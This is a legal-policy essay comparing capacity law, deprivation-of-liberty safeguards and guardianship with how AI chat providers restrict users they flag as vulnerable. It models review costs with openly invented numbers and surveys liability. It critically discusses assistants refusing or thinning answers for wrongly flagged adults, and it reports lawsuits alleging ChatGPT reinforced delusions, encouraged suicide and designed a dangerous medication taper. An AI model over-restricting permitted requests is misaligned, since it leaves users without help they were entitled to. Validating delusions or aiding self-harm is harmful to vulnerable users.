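C and KK might be memorable exceptions. For a more systematic view, Ruck Keene and colleagues collected the published judgments from the Court of Protection's first ten years, 381 from that court and 22 from the Court of Appeal. They kept the 40 in which someone explicitly disputed the person's current capacity and a judge made a final decision on it. They then recorded who had applied, what the experts said, whether the person spoke to the judge, and how far the judge followed the Act.

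In 22 cases judges found that the person lacked capacity, in 13 that the person had it, and in five that the person had it for some decisions but not others. Where judges found incapacity and named the missing ability, it was the ability to use or weigh information in 21 of 23 cases.

In 20 cases the independent experts and care professionals all agreed about capacity. The judge accepted their view in 16 cases. In the other four, the judge rejected it and found that the person had capacity. The judge had heard from the person directly in three of those four, and the fourth was an appeal.

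Only 13 people in the whole sample spoke to the judge. Excluding mixed results, judges found capacity in six of the 12 cases where they had heard from the person and in seven of the 23 where they had not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and people who can speak up for themselves may be more likely to have capacity in the first place.

The judges did not always follow the Act closely. In only 23 of the 40 cases did they consider whether anyone had helped the person to decide. They found at least some incapacity in 27 cases, but only 15 of those judgments addressed whether an impairment had caused it. Judges considered causation more often after the Court of Appeal stressed it in PC's case in 2013, doing so in 17 of 25 judgments from that year on, compared with 4 of 15 before. Some may only have learned to mention causation, but even a mention gives the losing side something to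 challenge.

These 40 cases are not typical. On a crude and generous estimate, published judgments make up about 0.34% of those the court might have produced. High Court judges, who take the most serious cases, heard three-quarters of the first-instance disputes, whereas district judges decide most welfare cases and rarely publish their judgments. So the 13 findings of capacity in these 40 cases don't show a person's odds of winning. Series and colleagues, whose research on the court's files from 2014 and 2015 the paper cites, found only four final declarations of capacity among the welfare cases. In eight of 52 completed section 21A challenges (15%), the court found that the person had capacity or that the authorisation failed on that ground.

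### Caseload and delay

The court received 10,647 applications under the Act from April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family court* (2026). The Ministry's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026) records 56,832 orders in 2025, 40% of which concerned deprivation of liberty.

Only a minority of these cases are challenges by the people concerned. In the last three months of 2025 the court received 2,199 applications about deprivation of liberty. 39 Essex Chambers reports that 1,315 of these used a streamlined procedure for authorising confinement outside the councils' scheme, and another 276 sought orders under section 16, which lets the court decide for the person. The remaining applications, about 600, should be section 21A challenges.

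Councils received 364,900 requests to authorise a deprivation of liberty in 2024/25, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of liberty safeguards England 2024 to 2025 statistical commentary*. On a rough comparison, there is less than one court challenge for every hundred requests. Many requests never lead to an authorisation, and many residents may be content, but others may not know that they can object or may be unable to. 39 Essex Chambers consider it "distinctly unlikely" that anyone who isn't actively objecting will have their situation scrutinised.

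Councils take an average of 126 days to deal with a request, though the legal limit is 21. The court has backlogs too. In July 2026, about 200 new property and financial applications were still waiting for staff to log them, according to 39 Essex Chambers. In *Court of Protection*, the justice minister Davies-Jones (2025) pointed to extra staff, more sitting days and a better case management system as remedies.

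The court can decide urgent cases quickly. C's case took three days from the letter instructing Dr Stevens to the judge's decision. The haste probably contributed to Dr Stevens's thin report, and it left MacDonald no time to visit C, who was too ill to come to court. He relied on notes of two conversations that the Official Solicitor's representative had with her.

### The human rights minimum

Frits Winterwerp entered a Dutch psychiatric hospital in 1968. Dutch courts repeatedly extended his detention without notifying or hearing him, and a prosecutor did not pass on all his requests for release. In *Winterwerp v the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that the detention was lawful but that he had not had a proper review.

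The judgment sets minimum requirements for detaining people for mental disorder. Except in an emergency, objective medical evidence must show a real disorder serious enough to justify confinement. The confinement may last only as long as the disorder does. The person must be able to go to a court at reasonable intervals and be heard, in person or, where necessary, through a representative. The Court also objected that Winterwerp had automatically lost control of his property when he was detained.

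*Shtukaturov v Russia* (2008) concerned legal capacity more directly. Pavel Shtukaturov's mother asked a court in St Petersburg to declare him incapable. The judge did not notify him and granted the request after a ten-minute hearing. Shtukaturov learned of the decision almost a year later, when he came across a copy among his mother's papers.

The European Court held that the judge should at least have seen him, because his own condition was the subject of the case. It also criticised the medical report for not explaining which actions he could not understand or control, and Russian law for offering no middle position between full capacity and none. English law does better on the last point because a finding covers only a stated decision. But 27 of the 40 people in the English study did not speak to the judge. Some were too ill, as C was. In other cases, Ruck Keene and colleagues could not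 tell whether anyone had considered having them do so.

### Guardianship in the United States

An American guardian may take over most of an adult's decisions for years, so a mistake in appointing one can do more harm than a mistaken finding in England about one operation. State law governs the process. The Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (2017), a model that states may adopt, sets out how the process is supposed to work.

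When someone files a petition for guardianship, the court cannot grant it unless the adult personally receives a copy and notice of the hearing. A court visitor meets the adult, explains the petition and reports to the court. The Act lets states choose whether to appoint a lawyer for every adult who lacks one or only in certain circumstances, such as when the adult asks. The court can order a professional evaluation, and must if the adult demands one. The adult normally attends the hearing and can call and question witnesses. The petitioner must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the adult needs a guardian and that nothing less restrictive would meet the adult's needs.

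An adult who has recovered, or who can now manage with support, may ask the court to restore their rights. Under the Uniform Act, once they present enough evidence to make an initial case, the guardianship ends unless someone proves it is still necessary.

Practice has often fallen short. The *National Study of Guardianship Systems* (Lisi, Burns and Lussenden, 1994) found that only about a third of the adults facing guardianship had a lawyer and that most hearings lasted no more than 15 minutes. Courts granted 94% of requests for guardianship and limited the guardian's powers in only 13% of their orders. These figures are old, and many states have changed their laws since. The high approval rate may partly reflect families going to court only when the need was obvious. The low rate of limited orders is harder to justify, because many people who need a guardian for their finances can still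 decide where to live or whom to see.

The National Council on Disability, a federal agency, concluded in *Beyond Guardianship* (2018) that every state has a process for restoring rights but that people rarely use it, partly because it can be confusing and expensive. Few people with advanced dementia will recover, so a low rate of restoration does not by itself show that the process is failing. But someone who has lost control of her money may struggle to pay a lawyer to help her regain it. The singer Britney Spears spent more than 13 years under a conservatorship, California's term for adult guardianship, and recorded and toured for much of that time. A judge allowed her to choose her own lawyer in July 2021 and ended the conservatorship that November.

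### What a restricted user lacks

These courts are slow, and some give the person little attention. Still, C could have her case decided by someone who worked for neither the hospital nor her family and who could order the hospital to stop. A ChatGPT user can complain to OpenAI, prove her age through its contractor or ask the model to reassess her. She might also sue under contract or data protection law, but the judge would mainly decide whether the company had broken its terms or the statute. No outside body is responsible for deciding whether she was too vulnerable for the ordinary service and, if she wasn't, ordering the company to restore it.

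The burden of proof also tends to fall on the user. The hospital had to prove that C lacked capacity, and it lost because the evidence was finely balanced. But when ChatGPT's estimate of an adult's age is uncertain, she has to prove her age to leave the teenage settings. A user whose messages suggest mania has to convince the assistant otherwise, and the assistant can withhold an answer without meeting any set standard of proof. A provider can reasonably reply that missing a suicide is far worse than giving out a helpline number unnecessarily, but KK's council could have made much the same argument about the risk of a fall in the bungalow.

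OpenAI's published rules somewhat resemble case law. The examples of the rope and the flight to Iceland, which anyone can read and criticise, guide the models in later conversations. But the company wrote these examples about imaginary users, with nobody to argue the user's side, and it can rewrite them at any time.

Courts publish decisions about real people, under initials such as C and KK, with reasons that other people can use. PC's lawyers persuaded the Court of Appeal that "because of" in the Act should be given its ordinary meaning, and judges then had to apply that reading in other people's cases. If a sleepless user convinces ChatGPT that she isn't manic and just wants to see the Northern Lights, she may get her flight times, and OpenAI might use the conversation to improve the next model. But the next sleepless traveller can't cite her case and will have to argue from the beginning.

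## How much procedure a lesser restriction needs

A chat assistant's decision not to list flights to Iceland doesn't need a judge's review. Under capacity law, small decisions don't go to judges either. A nurse or care worker typically makes a finding of incapacity alone, in a few minutes, without review by a second assessor. Comparing a withheld answer with C's dialysis case is therefore a bit unfair to the assistant, and it is better to compare each restriction with a capacity decision of similar weight.

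### The bedside finding

Suppose a care worker comes to wash a man with advanced dementia, and he doesn't seem to follow what she is asking. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act protects her from liability for washing him without his consent if she first takes reasonable steps to find out whether he can decide, and then reasonably believes that he can't and that a wash is in his best interests. She is protected even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If she has to hold his arm, she must also reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary and proportionate.

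How much procedure is reasonable depends on the stakes and on who is deciding. A daughter helping her father choose a jumper can rely on what she knows of him, while a surgeon about to operate should carry out and record a proper assessment.

Bigger decisions require more procedure. The barristers' case note *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) lists some intermediate steps. A person who lacks capacity and has no family or friends to support them must have an independent advocate once a hospital stay reaches 28 days or a stay in residential care reaches eight weeks. Under statutory guidance, councils should also review each care plan at least once a year.

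The care worker's finding involves almost no paperwork, but she is in the room with the man and knows how he was yesterday. She can try again after breakfast, and a colleague may hear him shout. A chat assistant's judgment is just as informal but has none of these checks.

### The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards

The law requires the most procedure when a hospital or care home confines someone. Parliament added the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards to the Act after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 in the case of HL, an autistic man whom a hospital had kept as an "informal" patient. HL's doctors had complete control over him, and no formal procedure governed how they used that control.

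Under the safeguards, the hospital or care home must ask the local council to authorise the confinement. The council appoints at least two assessors, who check that:

- the person is 18 or over
- they have a mental disorder
- they lack capacity to decide about staying there for care or treatment
- the confinement is in their best interests, and is necessary and proportionate
- it doesn't conflict with a valid advance refusal or a decision by their attorney or deputy
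- the Mental Health Act isn't the proper route instead.

A doctor assesses the mental disorder. A different professional, who isn't involved in the person's care, assesses the person's best interests. If the person meets every requirement, the council can authorise the confinement for up to a year and attach conditions. It also appoints a representative, often a relative, who keeps in touch with the person and can request a review or bring a section 21A challenge in court. Legal aid for the challenge doesn't depend on the person's means. In urgent cases the home can authorise the confinement itself, but only for a few days.

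Councils received 364,900 requests in 2024/25, or about 1,000 a day. The government originally expected about 21,000, according to 39 Essex Chambers. If that daily rate and the average wait of 126 days held steady, about 126,000 requests would be waiting at any one time. Someone waiting can spend months behind a locked door before an independent assessor arrives.

### How the safeguards came to cover so many people

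Much of the growth followed the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, which concerned a man called P and two sisters, MIG, who lived in a family placement, and MEG, who lived in a small NHS home. Under Lady Hale's test, which became known as the "acid test", people who lacked capacity to agree to their care arrangements were deprived of their liberty if their carers constantly supervised and controlled them and would not let them leave. It made no difference whether they were happy, how homely the place was, or why the staff supervised them.

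Hale's broad test was easy to apply. It rested on the humane concern that people who depend completely on others may be unable to complain, so someone independent should check on them from time to time.

Two families' accounts show how differently this worked in practice. In Open Justice Court of Protection's *Overturning Cheshire West and my Grandma’s experience of ‘the death house’*, a grandchild describes a grandmother with vascular dementia who should have had the safeguards in 2018 but never did. Nobody told the family that the safeguards existed. Preston and Preston, in *The irony and the AGNI*, describe years of traumatic experiences with the safeguards. They are glad to be rid of the safeguards and trust their own vigilance instead. Two accounts can't establish which experience is more common, but the second shows that procedure can burden the person it is supposed to protect.

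### The Supreme Court changes its mind

The 2026 case began when Northern Ireland's health minister proposed revising a code of practice. The revision would have let staff treat a person's evident contentment as consent to confinement, even if the person lacked capacity to decide about their care. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether this was compatible with Article 5. Lawyers call the case *AGNI*, after her office.

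On 2 June 2026, seven judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Lord Sales and Lady Simler, who wrote the judgment, held that the acid test had departed from European case law by making two of the relevant facts decisive. The European Court had long looked at a person's whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and treated no single factor as decisive.

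The judges compared each arrangement with the standard example of detention, a prison cell. They considered it a fairly limited restriction to lock a care home's doors so that residents who can't look after themselves don't wander into the street. They also treated coercion as necessary for detention. Someone who can say what they want, and is happy where they live, is hard to describe as coerced. A person who is unconscious, or so disabled that they can't form the idea of leaving, isn't being prevented from doing anything.

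Sales and Simler also gave practical reasons for the court to overrule its own earlier decision. The old test had caused difficulty and unjust costs, and the European Court was unlikely to correct it, because public authorities can't appeal there when a British court reads the Convention too broadly.

The judges also understood why the 2014 majority in *Cheshire West* wanted vulnerable people to have regular reviews and an independent person on their side, but held that this was not a good reason to widen the definition of a deprivation of liberty. Whether someone is confined is a separate question from whether they deserve protection. The same reasoning counts against calling a withheld answer a finding of incapacity simply because the user ought to have some way to object.

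### Consent without capacity

The judges also concluded that a person who lacks capacity to decide about their care can still consent to confinement for the purposes of Article 5. The person must be conscious of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of their living situation, and be able to show somehow that they accept it. Silence can be enough if they had a realistic opportunity to object. If their attitude is seriously in doubt, nobody may infer consent, and compliance is weaker evidence of consent when sedatives may be suppressing an objection.

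By this standard, neither MIG nor MEG had been deprived of her liberty. MEG took tranquillisers, had outbursts, and was sometimes physically restrained, but the judges considered her happy where she was. They left P's case open.

The ruling does not turn this kind of consent into consent under the Mental Capacity Act. Staff still have to meet the Act's ordinary conditions for care and restraint. But the person loses the representative, legal aid without a means test and the independent assessment of best interests, as 39 Essex Chambers explain.

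The charities Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society had argued against this outcome in court. They thought it risky to settle the law without the facts of a real person's life. They also argued that the European cases on consent came from countries where a guardian takes over all of someone's legal decisions. A man under such a guardian may understand his care home perfectly well, so it makes sense to ask whether he consents to living there. Whether the same reasoning covers someone whom an assessor has found unable to decide about the home is much less clear. 39 Essex Chambers add that nobody had shown the Supreme Court a European case in which a person without legal capacity, wrongly placed in a home by a guardian, fell outside Article 5 merely because they appeared content. This seems to be the most serious legal weakness in the judgment, but no victim can take it to Strasbourg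 because the case concerned no particular person.

The International Bar Association's *Rule of law* reports that the ruling alarmed disability charities, and that three of them called on the government to "act with urgency". The Canary warned that people who are locked in and sedated but don't actively protest will no longer count as confined. That overstates the ruling, given what the judges said about sedation and doubt. But a resident may keep quiet because she is afraid of the staff or doesn't want to be a burden.

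Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), recognises both reasons for silence. It tells staff to ask what the person understands and wants, not just whether they comply. Trying to leave or pushing a carer away can count as an objection, and the guidance tells staff who are in doubt to refer the case to the council or the court. The advice is sensible, but the staff who run the locked unit are often the first to judge whether a resident is content to be there.

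The number of requests should fall over time, though 39 Essex Chambers doubt that it will suddenly return to anything like 21,000. Judges are meanwhile working out what now counts as a deprivation of liberty. Most of their decisions depend on the facts of each case and do not bind other courts, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026). Open Justice Court of Protection's *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (2026) describes a woman called BW, who was objecting as loudly and as often as her condition allowed. Judge Hilder called her case "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards.

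A man called AR could express preferences, but Judge Burrows was not satisfied that he understood his arrangements well enough to consent to them. Consent made no difference, however, because the judge found that the arrangements did not confine him. The council offered to pay for an independent advocate for twelve months, and Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that the judge welcomed this as a safeguard.

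### Who checks the restrictions that remain

People like AR still live under restrictions that can interfere with private and family life, which Article 8 of the European Convention protects. In an October 2026 case about twin sisters, PK and MK, Burrows considered what Article 8 requires. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) quotes much of his reasoning.

The sisters lived together in a placement they could personalise, saw their family there and appeared not to object. The restrictions existed only so that staff could care for the sisters safely. Everyone agreed that they were not deprived of their liberty, and so did Burrows.

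Ms Kelly, a barrister in the case, argued that the sisters still needed an independent safeguard because the council imposed the restrictions, operated them and was the sole judge of whether they remained proportionate. She relied on *Nikolyan v Armenia* (2019), in which the European Court found a violation of Article 8. Armenian law had removed all of Nikolyan's legal capacity and allowed nothing between full capacity and none. The courts had relied on an out-of-date psychiatric report, and the system lacked adequate review and adequate protection against conflicts of interest. For a time, Nikolyan's guardian was his son, with whom he was in dispute.

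Burrows rejected the part of Ms Kelly's argument that called for an independent agent other than the state. PK and MK had not lost their legal capacity entirely, and English law already gave them several protections. Under the Care Act 2014, a council must involve the person in planning their care, keep the plan under review, look into suspected abuse, and provide an independent advocate for someone who would otherwise have substantial difficulty taking part. He also noted that the Court of Appeal had recently stressed the need for an advocate where there is no suitable relative.

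This may well be enough for two contented sisters. But Ms Kelly's point applies however much power the council has taken. A council that wants to save money on staff has a reason to judge a locked door proportionate, and an advocate can argue with the council but can't overrule it.

A chat provider cannot rely on Burrows's answer as easily. He could reject a further safeguard because the Care Act already supplied others, but no similar statute covers a vulnerability flag. The provider writes the rule, applies it, and decides whether it has applied it properly. This is an argument from analogy, since Article 8 directly binds states, not private companies. Withholding a flight search is also a far smaller interference than round-the-clock supervision, and under European case law, Article 8 requires the person to be more involved the more serious the interference is.

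### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

American courts have a test for how much procedure is enough, which comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In that case, a state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It wrote to him with its reasons and let him reply in writing. His benefits then stopped, and he could have a full hearing only afterwards, with back pay if he won. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

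The US Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. the private interest at stake
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The justices ruled against Eldridge. They thought a dispute about medical reports could mostly be settled on paper, unlike one about whether a witness is telling the truth. A judgment about a user's state of mind, based on a few messages, looks more like the second kind. Even Eldridge received reasons and a chance to reply before he lost his benefits.

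The test has a simple mathematical form. A safeguard is worth adding if:

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the cost of the safeguard, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a mistake without and with the safeguard, and L is the loss a mistake causes. The justices did not do this arithmetic, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a human can review each flagged conversation at a cost of 3 units. Without review, 88% of flagged users face a limit by mistake, as in the earlier example of a fairly accurate detector searching for a rare condition. With review, the figure falls to 20%, so the probability of a mistake drops by 0.68.

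If the limit is a slightly vaguer answer that harms a wrongly flagged user by 2 units, the review prevents an average loss of 0.68 × 2 = 1.36 units. The review's own burden is 3 units, so it isn't worth doing. If the limit is a message to her family that harms her by 500 units, the review prevents an average loss of 340 units and is clearly worth doing. The review breaks even when the limit harms a wrongly flagged user by about 4.4 units.

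A restriction too small to justify a 3-unit review can still justify a smaller safeguard. Suppose the assistant adds one sentence telling the user what it has assumed. This adds a burden of 0.1 units and lets enough people correct the assumption to cut mistakes from 88% to 70%. Even if a mistaken restriction causes a loss of only 2 units, the sentence prevents an average loss of 0.36 units, which is more than its burden.

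The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected soon after the decision that this approach leaves out dignity. Someone may reasonably want a hearing even if it wouldn't change the result, because being judged without being heard is itself an injury. One could add that injury to L, but nobody knows how large it should be, and a provider calculating L itself will be tempted to set it low.

### When the flag is right

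The calculation so far counts only people who are wrongly flagged. The other 12% are at risk, and if the provider waits for the review before it acts, they go without protection in the meantime. If waiting costs each of them D units, the condition becomes:

C + 0.12 × D < 0.68 × L

Suppose a limit does 10 units of harm to a wrongly flagged user. If a review causes no delay, it prevents an average of 6.8 units of harm and imposes a burden of 3. But if waiting does 50 units of harm to someone at risk, the delay adds 6 to that burden on average. The total of 9 is then more than the harm prevented, so reviewing first is no longer worthwhile.

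The provider could instead impose the limit at once and review it afterwards, much as Eldridge's benefits stopped before his hearing. Waiting for the review then doesn't harm the people at risk, but those wrongly flagged must put up with the limit until the reviewer lifts it. If half the harm to them has been done by then, the review prevents 3.4 units of loss instead of 6.8, which is still slightly more than the burden of carrying it out.

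Later review doesn't help if the provider has already told the user's sister that the user may be suicidal, because the sister can't forget it. In this example, sending the message unreviewed would make sense only if waiting did a person at risk more than about 2,800 units of harm, which it might if she could die within the hour. Trusted Contact handles this reasonably, with a quick human check and a contact the user has chosen. Her advance consent also makes a mistaken message less harmful to her.

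Reviewers can also wrongly clear people who are at risk, so a careless review can do more harm than no review. If 12% of people are at risk, reviewers wrongly clear a tenth of them, and each missed person loses 1,000 units, these mistakes add 0.12 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 12 units to the average loss.

### Where each restriction falls

The table lists an invented loss for each form of restriction and applies the 3-unit review to each, leaving out delay and missed cases. It also pairs each form with the part of capacity law it most resembles.

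| Restriction | Loss if mistaken | Net gain from review | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer | 1 | −2.3 | Everyday care on reasonable belief |
| Helpline instead of an answer | 2 | −1.6 | Everyday care on reasonable belief |
| Refusal | 3 | −1.0 | Everyday care, or higher if the question is urgent |
| Change of model | 4 | −0.3 | Just above everyday care |
| Restricted account | 60 | +37.8 | A lasting care plan, with regular review and an advocate |
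| Message to a third party | 500 | +337 | A serious decision that needs an independent check first |
| Suspension | 200 | +133 | A serious decision, though one that can be reversed |

None of these restrictions is of the most severe kind. A restricted user can close the app and ask a pharmacist, a friend or another company's assistant, while a person in a locked care home has no comparable option. Requiring two assessors and a court before every refusal would repeat the mistake of *Cheshire West* on a much larger scale, with waits longer than 126 days.

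A restriction needs much more procedure if it outlasts the conversation. A user who gets one unhelpful reply can rephrase her question, but she may not realise that a restriction on her account is affecting every reply.

The form of a restriction only roughly indicates how much it affects the user. A user loses very little if Claude gives no advice about handbags. But if an assistant refuses to tell her whether she can safely take two medicines together when the pharmacy is shut, she may guess. A provider that treats every refusal as trivial will overlook cases like this.

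### Millions of small restrictions

Suppose the detector from the earlier example runs on 800 million users a week, roughly as many as ChatGPT had in late 2025. It would wrongly flag about 8 million of them. If each of those users loses 2 units, the total loss is 16 million units a week, even though the restriction seemed too small to review.

Individual review still costs more than it saves at this scale. Checking all of the roughly 9 million flagged conversations would cost about 27 million units and prevent about 12 million units of loss. Scale does strengthen the case for safeguards that work on every conversation at once. If better testing raised the detector's specificity from 99% to 99.5% without missing more people at risk, about 4 million fewer users a week would be wrongly flagged, and the testing would cost about the same however many people used the product.

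Even someone who discounts the 16 million units by nine-tenths should want the provider to test how often it flags people wrongly. One reason for a discount is that small losses may not add up like this. On these figures, 8 million thinner answers are as bad as 32,000 mistaken messages to relatives, which is hard to believe. Perhaps a minor annoyance never amounts to a serious wrong, however many people it affects.

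The case for adding up small restrictions is stronger when they fall on the same person. A detector's mistakes cluster on certain people, because whatever misled it the first time is probably still there. A woman who mentions her bipolar disorder whenever she asks about her health might get a less detailed answer 200 times a year. At 2 units each, she would lose 400 units, nearly as much as from the mistaken message to her family. The burden of one review that permanently corrected the assumption would be 3 units, but a provider that weighs each reply separately would never carry it out.

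## Who answers for a wrong judgment

If a hospital wrongly overrides a patient's decision, the patient can sue, and the staff responsible may lose the right to practise. But when a chat assistant gives a woman less detailed answers 200 times a year because she mentions her bipolar disorder, she bears the whole loss.

### The section 5 defence

Touching someone without consent is normally a battery, and locking them in is false imprisonment. Most adults consent to such things every day without saying so, as when a nurse takes their blood or a taxi driver locks the doors. Someone who lacks capacity can't give valid consent, so anyone who washes or treats them could be sued or prosecuted. The government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* list battery, false imprisonment and breach of confidence among the possible civil claims, and assault and theft among the possible crimes. Someone who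 takes old clothes to a charity shop for a relative who lacks capacity could in principle be committing theft.

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* puts carers who took reasonable steps and held reasonable beliefs in the legal position they would be in if the person had had capacity and had agreed. This defence doesn't cover negligence, so a nurse who reasonably concludes that a patient can't decide about an injection is still liable if she carelessly injects the wrong drug. Nor does it allow anyone to override a valid advance refusal of treatment.

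A nurse who never checks a patient's capacity has no defence to battery, even if the patient did lack capacity.

### 119 days on a ward

The High Court case *Esegbona v King's Hospital* (2019) concerned a patient at King's College Hospital in London. Christiana Esegbona, who was in her sixties, arrived in October 2010 with heart failure. She later fell into a coma, needed a breathing tube in her throat and developed some cognitive impairment. By 11 February 2011 she was saying she wanted to go home.

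On 15 February a psychiatrist, Dr Bhavsar, set out what a proper assessment of Mrs Esegbona's capacity would require, but the staff didn't carry one out. In May Dr Bhavsar advised them to use a speaking valve, have relatives there to help interpret, and explain her options clearly. Instead, the discharge coordinator looked for a nursing home and wrote "not to be discussed with patient's family" in the notes. Staff planned to call security if relatives caused trouble. The hospital moved Mrs Esegbona to a nursing home on 14 June, and nine days later she pulled out her breathing tube and died.

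Judge Coe found that the hospital had falsely imprisoned a patient for 119 days and awarded £130 a day, or £15,470. The judge added £5,000 for "high-handed" and "oppressive" conduct, because the hospital had excluded the family, ignored its own psychiatrist three times and called no witness to explain the notes.

A psychiatric assessment on 6 June found that Mrs Esegbona lacked capacity to decide where to live. The hospital was still liable, because for months nobody had properly established whether she had that capacity.

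The hospital trust argued that Mrs Esegbona would have stayed in hospital anyway and should get only nominal damages. That argument had succeeded in the Court of Appeal in *Bostridge v Oxleas NHS Foundation Trust* (2015), where a man had been unlawfully detained for about 442 days. The court reasoned that damages should put him in the position he would have been in without the wrong, and that position would have been exactly the same. Judge Coe thought Mrs Esegbona's case was different because she had six children, two of them medically qualified, and a proper assessment might have led to a trial at home.

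39 Essex Chambers' *Esegbona v King's College NHS Trust* expresses surprise at parts of the judgment, including the finding that a month would have been long enough to settle whether the patient could go home. It also notes that the patient's daughter sued for false imprisonment, so the award isn't a direct precedent for claims under human rights law. The award of £130 a day is not much to a large hospital, and few patients have a relative who will spend years in court.

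### Losing the right to practise

NHS employers generally pay damages when their staff are at fault, so clinicians rarely pay them personally. Professional discipline affects the clinician directly. Doctors in the UK must register with the General Medical Council, and a tribunal can put conditions on a doctor's registration, suspend it for up to a year or erase it. An erased doctor must wait five years before applying to return. The regulators of nurses and social workers have similar powers. Under section 44 of the Mental Capacity Act, a carer who ill-treats or wilfully neglects someone who lacks capacity can go to prison for up to five years.

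Tribunals consider whether the professional is fit to practise now, so one honest, well-documented mistake about capacity will rarely end a career. But a doctor who repeatedly ignores the Act, or alters the notes afterwards, is in real danger of losing their career. Even when a complaint leads to no sanction, a named person may have to explain what they did and why.

### Answering for the opposite mistake

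Clinicians can't protect themselves by accepting every refusal. In *Arskaya v. Ukraine* (European Court of Human Rights, 2013), S., a 42-year-old man, entered a hospital in Simferopol with pneumonia and tuberculosis. He refused an examination of his airways, surgery and penicillin injections. He was also hallucinating, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a paranoid disorder. The doctors noted his refusals and explained the treatment to his mother, but did not establish whether he had capacity. He died twelve days after he arrived.

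The Court accepted that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if he dies as a result. But it held that the doctors had taken S.'s refusals "at face value" when his mental state was plainly in doubt, and that Ukraine's rules did not ensure a prompt and fair assessment. It found a violation of Article 2, which protects life, and awarded his mother €10,000.

Nobody proved that S. lacked capacity, and experts who examined the question six years later concluded that he had it. The Court didn't rule on whether the experts were right, because the doctors should have settled the question while he was alive. S. may also not have been properly informed, since he wrote in his diary of his "recovering body" five days before he died.

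Three of the doctors received reprimands, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the state, Ukraine. The court ruled against Ukraine again in *Spivak v. Ukraine* (2025), this time because a psychiatric hospital had kept a man and treated him by force despite a court order to stop.

Judge Coe held King's College Hospital liable for both kinds of mistake in a single judgment. The hospital had detained Mrs Esegbona unlawfully and had failed to warn the nursing home that she had pulled out her tube before. The judge found that proper supervision would have prevented her death that day, and awarded £3,500 for her suffering.

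Doctors may have to answer for wrongly overriding a refusal or for wrongly accepting one, so their safest course is to assess the patient properly and write down the result. They would find incapacity whenever they were in doubt if they feared only lawsuits over deaths, and would accept any refusal, as S.'s doctors did, if they feared only claims for battery.

The two pressures are probably not equal. A death brings an inquest and sometimes reporters, while a patient wrongly kept on a ward may never find out that she had a claim. This imbalance may partly explain the "protection imperative" that judges warn about. But a hospital lawyer can at least point to both kinds of case when a doctor asks what to do.

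### The lawsuits against providers

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In one case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says it directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

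More suits followed in September, when victims of a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada filed 30, according to The Guardian (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying its products were safe when they weren't.

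These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat many of them. But The Answer San Diego reports in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* that in April 2026 the company failed to stop a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The family says ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

Some of the suits concern the kind of users an assistant might restrict. A Californian with bipolar disorder says a lack of safeguards let ChatGPT drive him deeper into his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A company lawyer who read these complaints would probably advise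 caution with anyone who mentions both a diagnosis and a prescription.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family in a suit filed in October, says that Mathias Habib was a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. If this account is right, a detector of signs of mental illness might have found nothing until late. A provider that feared liability for such deaths would have reason to limit what its chatbot discusses with all teenagers, and with adults it might mistake for teenagers.

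In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, and a judge said it must stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The alleged danger was to her, so the decision is not a finding about his vulnerability.

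Providers miss some people who need help. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT recommended a crisis line. She died in February 2025, and her parents decided not to sue. NPR reports that most companies have tightened their chatbots' guardrails over the past year.

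### What state laws require

California's SB 243 requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. Someone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, but not how many went to people who didn't need them.

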